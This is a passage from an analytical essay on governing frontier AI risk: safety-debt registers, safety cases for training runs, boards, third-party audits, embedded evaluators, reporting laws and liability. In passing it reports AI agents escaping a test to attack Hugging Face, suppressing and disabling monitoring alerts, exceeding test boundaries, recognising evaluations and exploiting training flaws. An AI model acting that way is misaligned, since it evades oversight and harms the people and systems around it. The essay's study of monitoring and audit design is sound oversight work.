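| Safety claim | Staff will notice a repeated kind of harmful answer within a few days | Staff will stop a harmful action before it does irreversible damage |
| Known gap | The monitor may miss rare faults | Most sessions go unwatched, and the monitor checks the rest too late |
| Cost of closing the gap now | $2 million | $6 million, because the new monitor must follow actions across several systems and pause them |
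| Added cost of waiting | $0.2 million for each new product | $1 million for each new product |
| Exposure | 1% yearly chance of $10 million in harm, or $0.1 million a year | 1% yearly chance of $1 billion in harm, or $10 million a year |
| Owner | The head of the chatbot product | An executive who can withdraw the agent's access |
| Next review | In six months, or before the model gets new tools | Before the agent gets any new access |
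| Decision | Accept the gap | Constrain the agent until the new monitor works |

Accepting the gap is defensible for the chatbot. A better monitor would cost $2 million and take 20 years to prevent that much harm, and the company may have more dangerous gaps to spend the money on.

A new monitor for the agent would pay for itself in about seven months. But if engineers need six months to build it, $5 million of expected harm will accumulate in the meantime. The company can reduce that harm by letting the agent read files but not change them, and by requiring a person to approve anything irreversible. If those limits cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.05%, the expected harm over the six months falls to $0.25 million. The limits are worthwhile for society unless they cost more than $4.75 million in lost business.

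But if the company would bear only a tenth of any loss, the limits are worth less than half a million dollars to it. Even when a register reveals a hidden risk, managers may not count the whole loss unless company policy requires them to.

The estimates are also easy to manipulate. A manager who wants to keep the agent unrestricted can write 0.1% instead of 1%, which cuts the calculated benefit of the limits by about 90%. Someone outside the product team should make the estimate, because it may be impossible to prove the manager wrong. The card can at least record which number the decision depended on, so that others can review it later.

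OpenAI already does part of this for some models. Before releasing a covered model, it records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. Those conditions serve the same purpose as the review dates on the cards. However, the policy mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

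### Evidence before training continues

Controls on release do not protect against harm a model does during training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. AI developers can apply them to training as well as release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The word "continuing" is important because a model can learn new ways to misbehave during a run, so evidence from the first week may no longer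 hold in the fourth.

In its safety case for a training run, a company might argue that the model will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support this: the model cannot reach the internet, a monitor will detect it if it tries to, and staff can stop it in time. The company would need to attack its own network to test the first claim, plant examples of misbehaviour to test the second, and run timed practice stops to test the third. It would also need to check that no single fault could defeat all three measures.

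The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists practices that would supply some of this evidence. Developers would keep records of agents' actions that nobody, including the agents, could alter. They would penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training environments, and keep automated graders from seeing the models' reasoning. A monitor would alert the person on call and automatically pause a dangerous run. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and halt further work if that rate reached a set level.

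That last practice would be demanding. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. It may still have been below OpenAI's blocking level, but outsiders could judge that only if OpenAI published the level and the result. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still lack adequate safeguards when employees or customers use it.

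OpenAI had already gone through a similar process in August. Help Net Security reports that the company trained and tested models on a smaller scale, checked its safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment while its largest planned training run was on hold. The demand for evidence delayed a very valuable project, and stricter security requirements added significant research costs and delays. These measures still did not prevent the escape in September.

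By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it has less reason to trust a model's behaviour, and more on alignment and product controls once the model has wider access.

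### Who judges the case

A safety case can end up merely justifying a decision that people have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

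A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who would not be reluctant to reject it. OpenAI's November statement says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions those bodies see. If the usual procedure from the *Preparedness Framework* applies, the chief executive or his delegate can override the group's advice, and the board can override the chief executive.

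OpenAI's earlier rule left less room for judgement. MediaNama reports that under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI measured remaining risk by repeating capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. By 2025, it had dropped this method, calling it flawed, and it now assesses each safeguard more thoroughly. A broader assessment can use better evidence, but it is easier to loosen than a fixed limit.

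The written rules have sometimes lagged behind the models. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical capability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the document. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for hacking, and the new version does not seem to have appeared by then. The delay was less serious than a missing safeguard, because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards in the meantime. It still mattered, because staff and outsiders can hold a company only to rules they can read.

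Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework has included Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers its models could pose and the safeguards against them, and assesses the overall risk. The reports can cover models used only inside the company, which a system card written for a product launch may leave out. Readers can also compare successive reports to see whether Anthropic has changed an argument without saying so.

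Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports and decides what to do about them. The pledge it removed in February called for a pause if safeguards were inadequate. Without that pledge, the company can proceed even when a report clearly describes a danger.

### Boards and Anthropic's trust

A board should be able to stop executives who judge their own decisions too leniently. OpenAI's board committee can demand reports from the company's leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions. There seems to be no public example of the board reversing a release. This is hard to interpret, because outsiders would not see a veto if executives anticipated it and changed their plans.

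The best-known test of a board's power at an AI developer came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. He returned five days later, after a revolt inside the company and a public outcry, and directors who had opposed him lost their seats. Schuett warns that many details are not public and that nobody can tell what an internal auditor would have changed. An auditor's findings might at least have given the directors independent evidence to show staff and investors.

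Anthropic has tried to protect its directors from financial pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of shares that carries no right to profits but elects most of the company's directors. According to thezvi's analysis of the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, the founders together control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while employees have another class of shares with votes on certain special matters. The founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust.

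This seems to weaken the Trust when it is most likely to be needed. If the trustees wanted the board to stop a profitable project, the founders and employees might both lose a lot of money. The employees' votes are a partial safeguard because they depend almost entirely on shares pledged to charity. Employees will not get rich from shares they have pledged, though they may still want the charity to receive more.

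The rule could also favour safety. The founders would need the employees' support to overrule the Trust, and in November 2026 many employees were worried about the company's most powerful models. If enough employees with votes refused, the founders could not overrule the Trust. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no such vote but still helped defeat their board, so Anthropic may only have written down a power that employees would have had in practice.

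thezvi expects the Trust to take control of Anthropic from the founders once enough of them have left, but sees it as a body for good governance in general more than for AI safety. Experienced, honest trustees may still not recognise a thin safety margin unless somebody explains it to them.

### Pay tied to safety

Companies can also try to change executives' incentives by tying their pay to safety. After serious breaches of its own systems, Microsoft said in 2024 that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress with its security plans. No frontier developer seems to have published evidence that a safety bonus changed its decision about a model.

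The offshore drilling company Transocean shows how such a bonus can go wrong. In 2010, an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The company later told shareholders that it had had its best year for safety by its own measures, and paid its executives bonuses partly on that basis. Those measures gave weight to how often incidents occurred, and most of its rigs had done well. Incident frequency was a bad measure of tail risk because a single catastrophe hardly affected the count.

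A bonus for having few AI incidents would have the same flaw, and would also give staff a reason not to report them. Paying staff to close gaps on a safety-debt register or to investigate near misses thoroughly would be safer, because that work can be measured without a disaster. Someone who does not receive the bonus would have to decide which gaps mattered, or staff would close the easy ones.

### Internal reporting channels

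Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI promises to investigate and correct any breach it confirms. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with highly sensitive material left out. These summaries can help reduce structural secrecy, because an engineer who knows of a fault can find out whether the people approving the model also knew about it.

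In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy. Reports about that executive could go to the board. Schuett suggests internal auditors as another contact for whistleblowers, since they do not work for the managers an employee may be accusing. Legal protection can reduce the fear of retaliation, but an employee may also keep quiet out of loyalty to colleagues.

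An internal reporting channel can fail even when the message gets through, as the OpenAI employees' emails about monitoring showed. An independent route to the board might have led to a different answer, particularly if an auditor could have checked the claim. A route limited to policy breaches might not have helped, because a test can be risky without breaking any written rule.

Companies could show whether their channels work by publishing how many safety concerns staff raise, how long staff wait for an answer and how often a concern changes a decision. Few reports could mean that staff have few worries or that they don't trust the process. At least some of the people who told a reporter in November about the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI presumably no longer thought that raising their concerns internally was enough.

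## Audits, embedded evaluators and reporting laws

A company can overrule its own safety group and rewrite its own framework, so internal controls depend partly on outsiders who can tell when it does. Those outsiders need access to the relevant records, and their income should not depend on pleasing the company. Someone must also be able to act on what they find.

### What an outsider would need to see

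Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its release. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside groups tested GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and for tendencies such as deceiving its overseers. Such tests can reveal a dangerous capability, but safety margins can shrink in areas the tests don't cover.

Before the Hugging Face attack, an outsider would have needed access to internal models to study the one most responsible for it. The outsider could have learned from training records that models were earning rewards for probing their surroundings, from an honest incident log that agents kept getting around their limits, and from the employees' emails about monitoring that an objection had been overruled. The outsider would also have needed the same records for successive models, since a single inspection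 cannot show that a safety margin is shrinking.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Logs can therefore be misleading, so a careful auditor would compare them with a separate record that the agents could not alter.

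### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

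In the audit system studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, or about $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At the fees they received, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

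The researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

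A one-in-five chance of a re-check becomes a stronger deterrent over repeated visits. An auditor who invented readings on ten visits would have only about an 11% chance of avoiding a re-check on all of them.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of ordinary plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

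At the plants with the new arrangement, that figure fell to about five in 100. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution when the factory was not their customer, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported a suspiciously high number of readings just under the limit.

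Six months after the last audit, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the ordinary plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few ordinary plants had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

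The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment of auditors.

### How much of this applies to AI

AI evaluations have the same conflict of interest, because developers choose their evaluators and control their access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access again. The pressure can also be milder than in Gujarat, and the terms of a review can affect what the public learns even if nobody falsifies anything. In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether someone could make its open model gpt-oss-120b dangerous by training it further. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but disclosed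 that the review's scope was narrow and that its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval for what it published.

A common fund would be fairly easy to copy. Each developer could pay a levy to a body that hired the evaluators, so no evaluator would depend for its income on the company it was examining. Barkett and colleagues go further and favour funding from outside the companies and access that does not depend on the companies' cooperation.

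Random assignment is harder while there are so few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at the start of the experiment, but if only four groups could assess a frontier developer, the developer would still have a one-in-four chance of being assigned the group it would have picked.

Re-checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. Two groups testing a model may use different methods and reach different answers without either being careless, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, whereas two engineers can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. But a supervising body could test the auditors by planting known faults, such as a missing entry in an incident log or a model trained to misbehave in a particular way. Auditors would know that some faults were planted, but not which ones.

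Gujarat's regulator also had power over the factories. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the study plants that submitted audits. An accurate audit gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because they expected the regulator to read it and respond. A report on an AI company may not reach anyone with similar power to respond.

### Embedded evaluators

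An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its models and records. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, which would let them see most of what a conventional tester misses.

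Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. When it announced Faculty's role, Anthropic had not settled what evaluators could see or how they would report. Faculty does not seem to have published any findings yet.

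OpenAI's arrangements are more detailed. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*; thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with access to agreed models and periods |
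| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, was not yet fully agreed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

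These are serious investigations by capable groups. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. But none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The assessors also cannot read the company's internal chat, where staff might raise objections that never reach a formal report. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to learn how test results influence release decisions, which would come closer to showing whether the company overrules warnings.

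Goodfire's independence is also in question. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but thezvi thinks the present arrangement looks much like contract work.

Apollo's terms show how much a company can control an evaluation without dictating its conclusion. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If Apollo had heard about the emails on monitoring from an employee,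 it might have been unable to report them.

In return, Apollo can say publicly what it was unable to check and how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the pilot. It became relevant in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope of the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers from a group called Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

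The public therefore learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, it might have learned only that Apollo had worked inside OpenAI and found nothing alarming. But although Apollo has the right to complain, it has no way to compel OpenAI to give it wider access.

Another dispute concerns control over publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in September, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that as late as 5 October they were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed within days. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from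 new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only the ability to redact confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

### What governments can see and demand

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. NPR reports that they promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. OpenAI says its November agreements support that promise. The accord lets each company choose its auditor and sets no legal penalty for choosing a lenient one.

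The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask for access to the model and its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

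The Act applies mainly to models that developers offer in Europe. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess the risks of these models during development. But the Commission has less power over a research model that an American company never plans to sell, even though such a model caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use by requiring large developers to send the state risk summaries. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. By comparison, Europe could fine a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million for a breach. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so officials have no routine way to check a reassuring summary.

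New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois plans annual audits from 2028, which would provide the repeated measurements needed to detect a shrinking safety margin. But OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra within 2026, so annual audits could miss an entire model unless the law also required an audit after major changes.

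Two California proposals deal with the auditors themselves. The version of SB 813 that lawmakers debated in 2025 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in court. If developers could choose among those bodies, the most lenient might attract the most business, as in Gujarat. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help remove dishonest auditors, but Gujarat's certified auditors show that it would not be enough while clients still chose their auditors.

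| Check | Position in December 2026 | What it can see | What it can compel or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Agreements signed; scope of Apollo's work in dispute | Agreed models, records and staff | Nothing, but Apollo can publicly describe its limits |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluator | Faculty named; no findings published so far | Access promised on the level of an employee's | Nothing |
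| White House accord | Signed in September | Whatever each company shows its auditor | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August | Documents, models and source code | Safeguards, withdrawal from the market and large fines |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, incident reports and summaries on internal models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
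| Illinois's audits | Due from 2028 | Annual audits | Untested |

### Learning from accidents and near misses

Aviation has separate systems for punishing people and for learning from what went wrong. In the United States, pilots and other staff can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes names before sharing what it has learned. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional breaches they report within ten days, unless the breach involves a crime or an accident. Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI, with anonymous, no-fault reports.

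Such a system could have helped in 2026. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches happened in April. If Anthropic had noticed it then and told other developers, OpenAI would have had more than two months' warning before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have run its hacking test, but it would have known that a model had recently escaped from one.

Existing laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to governments. SB 53 gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Code gives signatories five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines are useful, but a law that mainly covers injuries will leave out many near misses. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided the deception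 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so any duty to report it would probably have depended on how officials read the deception clause.

Thorough reporting can also hurt the company that does it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint cites more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI had reported itself. A company that had searched its records less carefully would have had fewer incidents to report. Complete immunity would be a poor answer, because a developer could escape the consequences of any recklessness by reporting it. Aviation's compromise, which protects prompt reports of near misses but not concealment or serious harm, seems better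 suited to AI.

Major accidents need an investigator who can act without an invitation from the company involved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes independently of the Federal Aviation Administration and the industry. It can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine anyone, and claimants cannot use its final reports as evidence in damages suits. Manufacturers help it establish the facts but do not control its conclusions.

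No public body does this job for AI. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack by agreement with OpenAI, but their investigation did not cover most of the decisions that allowed the test to continue. An AI equivalent of the NTSB could have examined the emails, interviewed the executives and asked why the people responding to the July warning did not know about the message board. It would need technical staff and secure access to models, but it could start with a small team that investigates only the worst incidents.

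### Employees who talk to outsiders

Staff often know about a problem before any auditor does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues able to deal with the danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In Europe, whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

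SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger in another team's work may have to rely on more general law. The statute also does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report, although embedded evaluation relies on candid conversations with staff.

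In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, according to thezvi.

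Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence. A company must be able to stop staff from sharing secrets without permission, even for a good cause. But Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Such fear could damage embedded evaluation whatever the reason for the dismissals. Employees need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator, and they should be able to complain to someone outside the company if it punishes them for sharing that information.

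### Inquiries after the fact

An official inquiry can demand records that an invited evaluator could not obtain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. It can compel companies to produce documents and sue over deceptive claims, including claims about safety. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Senate committees can issue subpoenas and question executives in public, but they cannot fine a company or order it to change its tests.

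California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

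The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. Court-ordered changes could affect the company's safety margin far more than the penalties would.

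The suit is also some evidence that a government can act against an industry it depends on. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack. The threat of an inquiry may encourage caution beforehand, but an inquiry usually begins only after a safety margin has failed.

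### Cost, secrets and the danger of false comfort

Companies can reasonably object that audits take time and money. The direct cost looks small, since six evaluators working for four months would cost about $1 million if each costs $500,000 a year. But OpenAI's staff must also spend time answering questions, and delaying a release could cost far more. A sensible scheme would concentrate on the riskiest training runs and keep other checks light.

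Leaks are a more serious concern. An evaluator who sees how a company trains its models could take valuable ideas to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observation could discourage staff from speaking openly. Barring simultaneous work protects secrets, but it makes companies harder to compare and ties up scarce specialists. Evaluators could instead examine sensitive material on the company's own equipment and take away only their findings. A neutral third party could settle disputes over redactions. This would not fully solve the problem, because readers sometimes need information about how a model works to judge its risk.

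Tests by outside evaluators can be dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two of its external partners. Evaluators who lower a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities therefore need containment at least as good as the developer's.

There are also too few qualified auditors. Keeping a team the size of Apollo's in each of six companies all year would take 36 people, and covering every kind of risk would take many more, because Apollo is examining only one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field lacked a viable way to pay for the work. Steady funding from a common pool would give people a reason to train as auditors. Until there are enough auditors, lawmakers who demand a full audit of every model may mostly get quick audits.

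The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can certify good procedures while the danger grows, as happened with the 737 MAX. An auditor might confirm that an AI company held its review meeting, tested its model and filed its safety case, without noticing that the model had become much better at evading the monitor the safety case relied on.

The re-checks in Gujarat are a partial answer, because they measured chimney emissions and so exposed the failings of old audits that had also followed an approved procedure. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be for auditors to hide staged misbehaviour among ordinary work and record how much of it the monitors caught and how quickly staff stopped it. Repeating this on each new model and publishing the results would reveal a falling catch rate even in a year without an accident.

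## Liability, insurance and disclosure to investors

An audit can show managers that a safety margin is too thin, but if their company would bear only a tenth of any loss, they may still leave it that way. Courts, insurers and investors could each make the company pay for more of the risk it creates. That can change a decision only if the people who set the margin face the cost before an accident happens, and if the cost depends on how wide the margin is.

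### Losses too large to pay

The earlier example of a company that ignores any loss above its assets illustrates what legal economists call the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

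The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *x* is the cost of precautions, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident once the company has taken them, and *L* is the loss if an accident happens. If the company's assets *y* are smaller than *L*, and it cares only about its average result, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under either rule, a company with $1 billion in assets that caused a $10 billion accident could cover at most a tenth of the harm from those assets.

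| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Total expected cost to society | Cost to company, strict liability | Cost to company, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0 | 2% | $200 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Moderate | $5 million | 1% | $105 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Thorough | $12 million | 0.5% | $62 million | $17 million | $12 million |

Society would want thorough precautions. Under strict liability the company chooses moderate ones, but under negligence it chooses thorough ones because they free it from liability. If its assets were only $500 million, it would choose moderate precautions even under negligence, since they would cost it $10 million in total and thorough ones would cost $12 million.

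The negligence rule works in this example only because the court knows what thorough precautions are. It also gives a careful company no financial reason to ask whether it should build the product at all, because the company pays nothing for the remaining risk.

The largest developers now have a lot to lose. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. In November it raised about $107 billion more, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). Its shareholders therefore have a strong reason to avoid an accident that would cost $50 billion. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if an accident would cost $3 trillion, they have a financial reason to take into account at most about half of that.

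Victims might recover far less than the company's valuation suggests. A disaster big enough to produce such claims would destroy most of the shares' value, and the company might already have spent its cash. Anthropic has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*.

### Damages for disasters that did not happen

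In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that no company could pay compensation. He therefore proposes that courts collect some of that expected cost earlier, in cases about smaller accidents, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

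Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $1 million for the accident and $100 million for the catastrophe. If the company couldn't pay for the catastrophe, its expected cost under ordinary liability would be little more than $1 million. But if a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company's expected cost would rise by $100 million, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe.

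In a summary of his article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil limits the extra damages to cases where the best precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Harm caused by an agent that escaped from an unmonitored test might qualify, but libel by a chatbot probably would not.

Weil also wants strict liability for some AI harms. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that the law already imposes it for blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Without strict liability, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law, deciding not to build a system doesn't count as one.

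The punitive award depends on a probability nobody knows. If the court put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001%, the punitive damages in the example would be $1 billion. At 0.1% they would be $100 billion. Experts could honestly disagree by that much, and the accident might not show whose estimate was right. A company with less than $10 billion also couldn't pay the original award, so the judgment-proof problem would apply to punitive damages as well.

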